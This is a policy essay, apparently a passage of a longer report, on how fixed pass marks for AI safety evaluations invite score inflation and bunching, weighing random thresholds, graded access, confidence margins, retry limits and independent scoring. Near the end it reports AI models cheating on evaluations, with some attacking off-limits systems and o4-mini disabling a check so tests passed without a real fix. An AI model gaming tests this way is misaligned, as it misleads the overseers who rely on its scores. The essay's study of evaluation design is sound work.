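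Adding tasks also takes work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public suite of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

If a test draws 500 fresh questions at random and allows one attempt, a developer who wants about a 95% chance of clearing a 90% pass mark needs a model with a true rate of around 92%. The developer still stops improving the model once that chance seems good enough, so true rates could bunch near 92% while recorded scores scatter around it.

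### When does uncertainty help in theory?

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of making tests unpredictable to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood also used the comparison with unseen exams when they recommended more randomness in judging hospitals.

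But uncertainty can also spread an incentive too thinly to change behavior. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares an exam with police looking for speeding drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and that speeding is worth 1 per mile to a driver. If the police keep their positions secret, the chance of a fine on any mile is 10%. A fine of 15 then averages 1.5 per mile of speeding, so drivers obey the limit on all 100 miles. If the fine is 5, the average is only 0.5 and drivers speed everywhere, so the police do better to announce where they are and get 10 miles of obedience.

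*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies the same reasoning to students and concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to those who find learning difficult. By analogy, a company that would lose billions if its model failed might prepare for every kind of misuse that an evaluator could test. A small developer with little at stake might prepare for none of them, but a published list would at least get it to cover the kinds listed.

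In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer chooses at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk spreads effort more evenly, to avoid doing badly under either formula, but also has to be paid more for accepting the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract, where the worker knows the formula in advance, is better if the worker has no private information or isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has too little need for both tasks.

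The condition on risk matters for automated search. Suppose a program improves two safety skills, and a coin toss decides whether the score weights them 80/20 or 20/80. A program that maximizes its average score treats this as a 50/50 weighting, so it puts all its effort into the easier skill if the gains there don't run out. The people who run the program may be more cautious, but their caution affects the search only if they build it into the program's objective.

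The theory most favourable to randomness comes from Braverman and Garg, who assume that all movement is manipulation. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are qualified and the other half can fake the qualification at a cost equal to half the value of acceptance. Under any fixed rule, the evaluator accepts everyone or rejects everyone, and is right 50% of the time. If the evaluator instead accepts every applicant who shows the qualification and each of the others with 50% probability, faking gains no more than it costs, so nobody fakes and the evaluator is right 75% of the time.

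Braverman and Garg prove that, under certain conditions, the most efficient random rule gives nobody a reason to change their score. One condition is that going straight to a score never costs more than getting there in steps. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because one ten-point rise costs 10 while ten one-point rises cost 1 in total. The first fraction of a point costs so little that some developers will always raise their scores.

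If each point cost a constant 1 instead, a threshold drawn at random from a 12-point range would stop developers from raising their scores at all, because another point would add only 0.83 to the expected payoff. That would be ideal if developers could only fake their scores, but if they could also make their models safer, the random threshold would remove their incentive to do that too.

An evaluator who promises a random threshold may also be tempted to abandon it. Braverman and Garg show that a random rule that beats every fixed rule is unstable unless the evaluator is committed to it. Once everyone has submitted honest scores, the evaluator can get better results by switching to the most accurate fixed threshold, and developers who expect the switch will prepare for that threshold instead. Making the scores noisier can have some of the same benefits and is easier to commit to. For example,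 using only about 108 prompts creates about as much uncertainty around a fixed threshold of 90 as drawing the threshold at random from 85 to 95, although it also gives the evaluator less information about each model.

### Surprise inspections in Chile and India

Two field experiments found that unpredictable enforcement worked better than predictable enforcement. In both, people knew the rule but not when or where an inspector would check for compliance.

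Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022, *Slippery Fish*) worked with the fisheries authority during the 2015 ban to study 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and fined vendors $200, about two weeks' earnings, for selling hake. Researchers posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake.

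The share of stalls selling hake fell by 19.2 percentage points under unpredictable inspections and by 6.0 points under predictable ones, compared with circuits that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign. The 6.0-point drop could have been chance, but the difference between the two drops was statistically significant (p = 0.036). About half of the inspected circuits were also in areas covered by the campaign, so both figures are averages across places with and without it.

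Vendors also adapted by hiding the hake in coolers, or by putting fresh fish on ice and saying they had frozen it before the ban, a claim inspectors tended to accept. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that vendors learned these tricks sooner where inspectors visited often. Sales did fall less where inspections were frequent (7.0 points) than where they were rare (16.2 points), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

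The Indian experiment, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), tested roadside checks for drunk drivers in Rajasthan. The researchers assigned some police stations to hold every check at the best location in their area, and others to rotate randomly among the best three. A pilot in 2010 covered 40 stations, and the main trial in 2011 covered 183. Of these 223 stations, 147 held checks and 76 were controls, according to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of the trial.

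Where the checks rotated, accidents at night fell by 35% and deaths at night by 36%, although the evidence on deaths is weaker (p < 0.08). Fixed checks had much smaller effects. The difference between the two kinds of station was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives the reductions from rotating checks as 17% and 25%, but the main text gives those figures as averages for all stations that held checks.

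Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checks were. The more often police checked a fixed location, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night, while police who rotated their checks kept catching them. But rotation isn't always best. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that if drivers had known from the start how intensively and for how long police would check, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checks on the drivers' favourite road.

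These results provide little evidence about a hidden pass mark, because everyone in both experiments knew what the law required. Vendors facing random inspections might also never be inspected, whereas every model that reaches a gate takes the test. Random inspections are more like drawing test questions at random or conducting surprise audits of models already in use. Unannounced backchecks in Gujarat caught false readings in much the same way as such audits would.

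The experiments do support the more general point that uncertainty works until people learn how to get around it. Vendors found ways around inspections within a month, after only a handful of visits. A search program that gets a pass/fail result every half hour could learn much faster.

### Is it fair to refuse a model by chance?

In the example, 200 models finish between 90 and 95 after their developers raise their scores by the full 5 points. All of them would pass a fixed line at 90, but about 50 fail the random line on average. About 38 of the 100 models that finish between 87.5 and 90 pass it. A developer whose model was refused at 93 could reasonably complain that a worse model had passed the month before.

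Braverman and Garg recognize that the law may rule out a randomized scheme, for example by requiring that applicants with identical features get identical outcomes. Truong and colleagues warn that private tests can make it harder for outsiders to audit the evaluator or hold it to account.

An evaluator can meet part of the objection by drawing a single random threshold for all models submitted in the same round. Two models with the same score then get the same verdict, and no model fails while a lower-scoring one passes. The evaluator could publish the range and the method beforehand and hold the draw in public once submissions close, which would make it harder for the evaluator to abandon the draw after seeing the scores.

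Fixed thresholds also refuse some models by chance, because test scores are noisy, but this only partly answers the complaint. A random threshold adds error on purpose, whereas measurement error is unintended, so a regulator would have to show a court or the public that the benefit was worth it. The envelope result makes that harder, because under its assumptions a random threshold doesn't increase the total amount by which developers improve their models.

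The accidental passes are a more serious problem for a safety gate, since the public bears much of the risk. If 90 is the lowest acceptable score, the evaluator should pick the threshold at random between 90 and 100 instead of between 85 and 95. The threshold could then be stricter than the minimum standard but never more lenient. But developers whose models start below 87.5 would give up, and the gate would reject some models that met the minimum standard.

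## Would a graded threshold help?

Under a graded threshold, permission or reward rises with the score. The random threshold gave a model that scored 87.5 a one-in-four chance of full release. A graded threshold could instead let the developer offer that model to a quarter of its market for certain. In theory, a smooth rise removes most of the bunching, and tax reforms in Pakistan and the United Kingdom suggest the same. But a rise in a few large steps can cause more bunching than a single threshold, and some releases can't be partial.

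### The same incentive without the lottery

As before, suppose release adds 10 to a developer's payoff and raising a score by d points subtracts 0.1d². If access rises evenly from none at 85 to full at 95, each point in that range adds 1, which is also the average gain per point when the evaluator picks the threshold at random from that range. A developer who cares only about the average payoff therefore makes the same choices under both rules.

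The graded rule has some practical advantages. Two models with the same score get the same treatment. The evaluator can publish the whole schedule, so there is no secret to leak, and a developer can't resubmit the same model in the hope of a lower threshold.

A graded threshold still rewards rerunning a noisy test, but a near miss gains less from it. For the earlier model, with a true rate of 88% and 500 new prompts per run, ten tries instead of one raise the chance of passing a fixed line at 90 from 9% to 62%, which is worth 5.3 to the developer. On the slope, the best of ten runs averages about 2.2 points above the true rate, which is worth 2.2. Likewise, a sympathetic grader who nudges a model from 89 to 90 gives its developer 1 instead of 10. The drawback is that small nudges now help the developer anywhere between 85 and 95, not just next to the line.

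### Steps are not slopes

Many graded rules rise in steps. Suppose the evaluator grants half the value of release at 85 and the other half at 95. A step worth 5 justifies raising a score by up to √(5/0.1), or 7.1 points, so models up to 7.1 points below each step move up to it. Together, the two steps affect models across about 14 points of the score range, compared with 10 for the single threshold.

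The table shows where models finish if 40 start at each whole-number score from 70 to 99. The counts include models that developers raise to a given score and any that were already there.

| Rule | Final scores |
|---|---|
| One line at 90, worth 10 | 440 at 90 |
| Two steps, at 85 and 95, worth 5 each | 320 at 85 and 320 at 95 |
| Five steps, evenly spaced from 85 to 95, worth 2 each | 80 at 85, 80 at 87.5, 120 at 90, 80 at 92.5 and 240 at 95 |
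| Even slope from 85 to 95 | 40 at each whole score from 88 to 94, and 240 at 95 |
| Tapered slope from 85 to 95 | 40 at each half point from 88 to 95 |

The even slope has a kink at 95, where further points stop earning anything, so developers who can choose a score exactly will stop there and models pile up. The tapered slope avoids this because each extra point is worth 2 at first and steadily less after that, reaching nothing at 95. Developers then close half the distance to 95, and no score ends up with more models than its neighbours. For example, a model that starts at 85 finishes at 90, and one that starts at 91 finishes at 93.

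These schedules change which models improve and how visibly the results cluster. If starting scores are spread evenly, they don't change the total improvement, for the same reason that randomizing the threshold didn't.

### Pakistan's switch from notches to kinks

In 2008 Pakistan added a second income tax schedule for wage earners. It kept the existing notched schedule, and taxpayers could use whichever gave them the lower bill. Kleven and Waseem used tax records to compare wage earners' bunching before and after the change.

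Suppose, using invented rates, that the old schedule taxes a person's whole income at 5% if it is 300,000 rupees or less and at 7.5% if it is higher. Above the threshold, the second schedule charges 15,000 rupees plus 20% of income over 300,000. Earning one rupee over the threshold then adds a fraction of a rupee to the bill instead of about 7,500. The two bills are equal at 360,000 rupees, and above that the old schedule gives the lower bill. For anyone who picks the lower bill, two kinks replace the notch: the rate on extra income rises at 300,000 and falls at 360,000.

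The real reform also raised the thresholds, so most of the old ones no longer had a notch or kink. Bunching there disappeared, except for a small amount at 500,000 rupees. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to a separate rule that exempted many wage earners below 500,000 from filing a return, which left a notch in place. At the new kinks where the rate rose, they found little or no bunching, and none that was statistically significant, although the rate on extra income jumped to between 20% and 60%.

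Even the small amount of bunching may have come partly from taxpayers' confusion. They bunched only below the kinks, as they would at a notch, whereas a kink should attract people from both sides. About 20% of the taxpayers who should have used the new schedule calculated their tax with the old one.

The records cover only one year after the reform, and about 90% of wage earners in the dominated regions hadn't responded even to the notches. Friction could therefore explain part of the weak response to the kinks. An automated search with less friction might stop at a kink more often than Pakistani employees did, so the tax evidence may overstate how well a slope that ends in a kink would work on AI models.

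### The United Kingdom's property tax

Until December 2014, UK home buyers paid stamp duty of 1% of the whole price on a £250,000 home and 3% of the whole price on one costing slightly more. The tax was £2,500 at £250,000 and £7,500 one pound higher. From 4 December, each rate applied only to the part of the price within its band, with 2% due between £125,000 and £250,000 and 5% in the next band. The tax on a £250,000 home was still £2,500, but the next pound added five pence instead of £5,000. The *Stamp Duty Land Tax Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) state that the change removes such "cliff edge" increases and the price distortions around them.

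Piggott (2015), in *House Prices 2014-2015*, an analysis for the Greater London Authority, reports that the share of house sales just below £250,000 fell from over 5% in 2014 to about 1.5% in May 2015. A single month is a small sample and house prices were changing anyway, but neither seems likely to explain such a large fall right at the old threshold.

Scotland replaced the British tax with its own in April 2015, also with kinks instead of notches. Borbely (2018), in *Limiting the distortionary impacts of transaction taxes*, estimated that under the old rules, sales in the £5,000 band just below the £250,000 threshold were about 2.7 times larger than they would have been without it. Borbely (2021), in *Limiting the distortionary effects of transaction taxes*, followed sales under the new tax to the end of 2017 and found that bunching continued at only some thresholds and was small there.

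The Scottish change also created a temporary notch in time. In January, the government announced rates that were higher than the existing ones for homes above £333,000. In March 2015, the last month before the new rates took effect, sales of those homes were about three times the number Borbely would have expected. An AI regulator that announces a stricter schedule months ahead could see a similar rush of releases just before the schedule takes effect.

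The evidence from commercial property, which moved to the new kind of schedule in March 2016, is less consistent. *Responsiveness of commercial transactions to Stamp Duty Land Tax* (Owen, Fradley and Claridge, 2021) reports 857 sales between £250,000 and £275,000 in the year before the change and 1,606 in the year after, as would be expected if the old notch had been keeping sales out of that band. But sales between £150,000 and £160,000, just above another old notch, fell from 1,806 to 667 even though the tax on them had also fallen.

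A graded threshold would still give developers a reason to inflate safety scores, but there would be no single point at which inflating them was especially rewarding. Similarly, Scanlon, Whitehead and Blanc (2017) argue in *A taxing question* that stamp duty still discouraged people from moving house after its notches were removed, much as it had before.

### Why a flatter rule can be more accurate

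An evaluator can sometimes make better decisions by giving a score less weight than seems warranted. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows this for an evaluator who wants to match each person's treatment to a hidden quality, as when a college uses test scores to judge ability. Scores become less informative because people differ in how strongly they respond to the incentive to inflate them, whereas if everyone added 3 points, the evaluator could subtract 3.

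A small example in the spirit of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose developers differ in how safe their models are and, independently and to the same extent, in their talent for inflating scores. The evaluator sets each model's access at the average plus w times the gap between its score and the average score. Developers inflate more when the score counts for more, so each one's inflation is its talent multiplied by w. The average squared error in access, as a share of the error from ignoring scores altogether, is then

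(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving real differences in safety too little weight, and the second is the damage from inflation. Taking scores at face value (w = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring them. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the weight to suit the latest scores ends up with a weight of about 0.68 and an error of 0.32. The best weight to commit to is about 0.59, which gives an error of 0.29.

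As with a random threshold, the evaluator would be tempted to abandon the rule. Developers inflate scores less when the rule gives them a weight of 0.59, so the best weight for the resulting scores is 0.74. Switching to that weight would cut the error to 0.26, but only until developers came to expect the switch. To stick to the flatter rule, the evaluator therefore has to knowingly make some decisions worse than the data would allow.

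Frankel and Kartik add that the rule should be flatter for data that are easier to manipulate. For example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of their credit they currently use, a credit score should give more weight to the length. By the same logic, a safety schedule should give less weight to a published benchmark than to a test whose questions developers haven't seen. Frankel and Kartik's theory covers only linear rules, and they leave other shapes to future research.

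*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a decision that has to be yes or no. An evaluator wants to approve only applicants who meet a basic standard, but applicants can secretly falsify what the test measures, at a cost. The best test in the paper applies a stricter standard in practice, but still gives applicants who fall short of the basic standard some chance of approval. That chance leaves them with less to gain from faking, as in Braverman and Garg's example.

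The drawback is that the evaluator knowingly approves some models that don't meet the standard. Applicants who do meet it also falsify, because they have to reach the stricter line. *Test Design Under Falsification*, another version of the paper by Perez and Skreta, describes a test with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. This test gives the evaluator at least half the value of knowing the truth. Where access can be partial, an evaluator could grant 40% of full access instead of a 40% chance of approval and give the same incentive.

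### Grading access to an AI model

AI companies already grade access to some extent, as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. An evaluator could go further and tie the number of users, or how much each can use the model, to the safety score.

Even if access rises evenly with the score, the developer's reward may not. If the first quarter of customers bring in half the revenue, a developer gets half the value of release at 87.5, and each of the first few points above 85 is worth far more than each later one. Any public launch also brings publicity, however few customers the model has, which creates a notch at the bottom of the schedule. Real releases also widen access in steps, such as from employees to selected businesses to the general public.

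A developer can also sell the same model under different safeguards. Suppose a rule allows the finished product to respond unacceptably to at most 5% of harmful requests. A model that scores 87 without a filter fails on 13%, so a filter has to catch at least 8 of every 13 failures. At 90 the filter has to catch half of them, at 94 a sixth, and at 95 the model needs no filter. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests and annoys more customers, so each extra point on the model's own score gives the developer a modest benefit.

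The finished product's failure rate would probably still bunch at 5%, because that limit is a fixed line. The calculation also assumes that the filter catches failures as well in a safer model as in a less safe one, but the failures that remain in a safer model may be the hardest to spot.

Safety grades are less like a graded threshold than they appear. In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that sorts chatbots into five grades by how often their responses violate its safety guidelines. Four of the grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of two small open models. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference system violates the guidelines 2% of the time.

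| Grade | Definition | Violation rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A developer that cuts its violation rate from 3.1% to 2.9% moves from Fair to Good. Cutting it from 2.9% to 1.1% prevents nine times as many bad responses but leaves the grade the same. The grades don't decide whether anyone may release a model, but the boundary between Fair and Good becomes a notch if a large customer buys only models graded Good or better. Even without such a rule, buyers may treat the grade as a summary of quality. Carmakers bunched at the points where rounding changed the number on a window label. A customer who used the violation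 rate itself would give developers a reason to keep improving within a grade.

### When release can't be partial

The main objection to graded access is that some releases are all or nothing. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer can't take them back. Giving the weights to a tenth of the public is close to giving them to everyone, because one recipient can pass them on.

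Partial access may also do little to prevent a harm that one person can cause. Suppose 20 people would use a model to help make a biological weapon, and a developer offers it to a random quarter of the public. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets access is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A random line could be safer than a slope against such a harm. Given four models that score 87.5, a developer using a random line would on average release one to everybody and hold back three, while a developer using a slope would release all four to some people.

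One reply is that a company can choose who gets access first instead of granting it at random. It can check who its customers are and start with those it has most reason to trust, though this depends on how good the checks are. It can also offer a model through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, long before it considers publishing the weights. Hosted access can then expand gradually, with a separate pass/fail threshold for publishing the weights.

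Graded access can also include a strict minimum. If nobody may use a model that scores below 90, access can rise evenly from zero at 90 to full at 100, so there is no jump at 90 to cause bunching. This has the same drawbacks as a threshold chosen at random between 90 and 100, since developers with weaker models give up and some acceptable models get only limited use.

If some jump in reward is unavoidable, a smaller one still reduces bunching. Suppose a score of 90 brings half the value of release, and the other half is added evenly between 90 and 100. In the running example, 200 models then stop at exactly 90, compared with 440 when the whole reward comes at 90.

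A regulator can't grade the release of weights, because a developer either publishes them or doesn't. It could still charge a fee that shrinks as the score rises above the minimum, so that a narrow pass earns the developer less than a comfortable one. The fee would give developers less reason to stop at the minimum, but it wouldn't limit the harm from a model that had passed by luck or manipulation. Where one false pass could be catastrophic, the evaluator needs a hard threshold and better evidence that a model is on the right side of it.

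## What else would make a pass more informative?

An evaluator can make a pass more informative without changing the pass mark. It can demand proof that a model is no worse than before, allow a margin for error, limit retries, have someone independent do the scoring, or publish the scores. Developers would still aim for the lowest passing result, but a model that just passed would be more likely to be as safe as its score suggests. With most of these measures, evaluators would also reject more models that are acceptable, unless the tests were larger.

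### Who has to prove what

The capability gate that Chen and colleagues used rejected a model only if the tests showed it was worse than the untrained one. Smaller tests make a drop harder to detect, so a developer who just wants to pass has an incentive to run the smallest test allowed. At 70% accuracy, the gate would allow a drop of about 25 points on a test with 50 prompts, 13 points with 200 and 4 points with 2,000.

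A non-inferiority test reverses this. The evaluator first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the largest loss that wouldn't matter in practice. Let d be the new model's true accuracy minus the old one's. The test, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes it for prediction models, starts by assuming that

d ≤ −Δ,

meaning that the new model is unacceptably worse. It accepts the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, which happens when the lower confidence bound for d is above −Δ. Weak evidence gives a wide interval and a low bound, so now it counts against the developer.

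*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns that a confidence interval containing zero is not valid evidence that two methods are equally good, though people often treat it that way. It requires the margin for calling them equally good to be fixed before anyone sees the data, uses 2 points for its own accuracy comparisons, and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would be much worse than a review.

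Suppose an evaluator wants to rule out a 5-point drop, using a one-sided 5% level and different prompts for each model. If both models have a true accuracy of 70%, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 1,040

prompts per model. With only 200 prompts, the new model would have to score 2.5 points higher than the old one to pass. An undamaged model would manage that only 29% of the time, so the gate would wrongly refuse 71% of undamaged models.

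All ten of Chen and colleagues' winning models scored lower than the originals on instruction-following, so all of them would probably have failed a 5-point rule applied this way. Rejecting the five that lost 9.5 points or more may well have been right. Agents facing the stricter rule might also have found less damaging methods.

Pairing makes the test much more efficient. Both models answer the same prompts, and the evaluator looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, prompts that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. If two equally accurate models disagree on a share q of the prompts, the number needed is

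n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / 0.05².

If two models were each 70% accurate and their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of the prompts, and the gate would again need 1,040 prompts. About 500 prompts are enough if they disagree on 20%, and about 200 if they disagree on 8%. A safety-trained model probably agrees with the original on most prompts, so even a quick gate might support a 5-point rule if the training changes few answers.

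*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it adds statistical power without requiring more prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared pairing with the formula for separate samples in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), using 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15, which would bring 1,040 down to about 480.

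These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Models tend to do well or badly on whole subjects, so 500 prompts on a few subjects give an evaluator less information than 500 unrelated ones. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number to 6.

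Researchers already use non-inferiority tests on AI models, though not as safety gates. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models were within 3 points of the top version on 542 tasks. After a correction for testing several sizes, the p-values for three of the models were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so two narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff. A developer whose model missed a safety gate this narrowly would have a strong reason to try another analysis, so bunching could reappear just below the p-value cutoff. Nobody appears to have tested how an automated search responds to a gate based on a non-inferiority test.

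### Leaving room for error

The same principle works for a pass mark. The evaluator can require the lower confidence bound, rather than the score itself, to be at least 90. On a test with 500 prompts and a one-sided 5% level, the model then needs 462 acceptable responses, or 92.4%, instead of 450. The table shows how often models would pass a single test.

| True rate | Score of at least 90, 500 prompts | Lower bound of at least 90, 500 prompts | Lower bound of at least 90, 5,000 prompts |
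|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 9% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 90% | 54% | 4% | 5% |
| 91% | 81% | 15% | 76% |
| 92% | 95% | 41% | Over 99% |
| 94% | Over 99% | 94% | Over 99% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates lucky passes by the 88% model, but it also rejects a model with a true rate of 91% most of the time. A test ten times larger would prevent most of those rejections. The stricter rule, unlike the simple pass mark, would therefore give developers a reason to pay for larger tests.

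Showing that failures are rare requires a very large test. An earlier section mentioned a rule of thumb that AI agents should cause catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. Even if an agent never failed, it would take about 3,000 scenarios to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

At a ceiling gate, the evaluator would require the upper confidence bound on a dangerous capability to stay below the threshold. That accounts for sampling error but not for testers failing to bring out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities in an early test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A score of 5% on 500 tasks has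 an upper bound below 7%, so an ordinary confidence interval would not have shown that the model could do this much better.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, includes a safety margin that covers more than sampling noise. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then apply their criteria with a margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its abilities, and safeguards that people might get around.

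The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Each developer chooses its own tiers and margin, and describes and justifies them in a report to the EU's AI Office. A developer could choose a narrow margin, but it would have to defend that choice in the report.

Early-warning levels serve a similar purpose in companies' own policies. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks relied explicitly on a safety buffer, a gap between the first signs of a capability and a dangerous level of it. The gap should leave time to prepare stronger protections, but it could be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests. The early signs and the dangerous capability could also appear together, leaving no warning. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that the gap is large enough is poorly supported.

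Adding a published margin to the pass mark moves the bunching without shrinking it. In the running example, raising the pass mark from 90 to 93 leaves 440 models at exactly 93 instead of 90. It also leads to 120 fewer releases, because developers whose models start at 80, 81 or 82 give up.

Raising the pass mark from 90 to 93 still helps if the real danger starts below 90. A model that just passes after gaining 2 points from a lucky draw or a lenient grader would then have a true score of 91 instead of 88. The margin gives much less protection against a model that has learned the test.

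Older industries sometimes use two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where the risk of a member of the public dying is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A plant that only just meets the first threshold still has nearly 100 times the risk allowed by the second, so its pass clearly doesn't mean that its risk is broadly acceptable.

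### Counting the attempts

Every rule so far assumes a single test. In an earlier example, ten fresh tries raised one model's chance of passing from 9% to 62%. A confidence bound can fail in the same way if the developer keeps retesting.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tries. If a model exactly at the line should have at most a 5% chance of passing in ten tries, each try can have at most a 0.5% chance. This works even if the tries aren't independent. On the 500-prompt test, it raises the required score from 92.4% to about 93.5%. A model with a true rate of 94% would then pass any one try only about 70% of the time. A developer who passes on the first try must also meet the stricter score set for ten tries.

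An evaluator can reduce that waste by giving the first try 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later try half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 5% however many tries there are. The standard rises with each try, which makes it harder to pass by retrying until lucky, and a developer who is confident in a model loses little. An evaluator who wants to check results as they come in and stop at any time also needs a stricter cutoff, roughly twice as high in Kotawala's leaderboard analysis.

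Dividing the 5% error rate among candidates works badly for an automated search. With 150 candidates, each would get about 0.03% and need a score of around 94.5% to pass. It makes more sense to let the search use its own test freely, pick a winner, and then test that winner once on questions not used in the choice. The ordinary 5% level is enough for this confirmation, however many candidates the search tried. But if the developer uses a failed confirmation to choose the next candidate, those questions have influenced the choice and the evaluator needs new ones.

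Someone has to write the new questions, and some good models will fail a single confirmation test. According to the table, a model with a true rate of 92% would fail it 59% of the time. A larger confirmation test would help with this problem too.

Limiting attempts requires a reliable record of them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each agent had to describe its method, including the training data and settings, before training began. The system froze the description before any result came back. A monitor checked it against the code, and the evaluator did not score any method whose code had changed since approval. An evaluator could use the resulting record to count attempts, although the procedure itself doesn't limit them.

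A register of test runs is much more informative if an outsider holds the questions. If the benchmark is public, a company can practise on its own copy and register only the last run.

The best evidence on AI models comes from research rather than release decisions. Thomas and colleagues rechecked false effects on the next model released, and nearly three-quarters disappeared. This supports repeating a selected result on something new, but it doesn't show how many unsafe models a confirmation test would catch.

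### Who does the scoring

In New York and Gujarat, false passes fell sharply once people with less stake in the result marked or checked it. The European Commission's chapter partly follows this approach by requiring developers to bring in independent external evaluators for each major risk, in addition to doing their own tests. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially or operationally and the developer doesn't control its conclusions.

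The developer still appoints the evaluator and gives it access, time and computing resources. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that searches early and can't find anyone qualified can go ahead without an outside evaluation if it allows for the extra uncertainty. The chapter doesn't require the random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements used in Gujarat.

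It also contains a notch. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must have no other grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. Meeting the conditions also spares the developer some reporting and publication, so developers have a reason to score just low enough to qualify.

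The four firms that will evaluate OpenAI's models from inside the company can see more than an outside evaluator with a few weeks of access. But OpenAI agreed the terms with them, and an evaluator that hopes for another contract might be reluctant to report a near miss as a failure. The firms also have reputations to protect, and whether this happens at AI companies is unknown.

Independence alone doesn't make a score reliable, because the model being tested may cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were off limits. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

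AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. This review is slow, and AISI warns that faster release schedules may not leave outside evaluators enough time for it.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found in its own records that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 software repair tasks by writing code that satisfied the automated tests without properly fixing the problem. In one case, it disabled a built-in check instead of fixing the bug that set it off. Five tasks in 498 is about one percentage point, enough to move a score from 89.5 to 90.5.

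In these capability tests, cheating makes a model look more able than it is. This errs on the side of caution at a ceiling gate, but produces a false pass at a floor gate for general ability. Reviewers should also read a sample of failures, because correcting only the passes lowers scores, just as re-marking only near-failures raises them.

An outside evaluator who doesn't know a model well may fail a safe model by mistaking a harmless response for a harmful one, or may miss a dangerous capability that the developer's own engineers would have found. The two institutes' reviews show that careful checking catches false passes on AI models. There is still no comparison like the one in Gujarat, in which evaluators chosen by the developers and evaluators assigned at random test the same models.

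### Publishing the distance and checking later

A "pass" doesn't show how close the model came to failing. It would be much more useful to publish that the model gave 466 acceptable responses out of 500 on its third attempt, with a lower bound of about 91% against a pass mark of 90%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that reports comparisons between models in this way, giving the size of the difference, a confidence interval and the number of prompts. Chandrahas wrote it because evaluators usually report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better.

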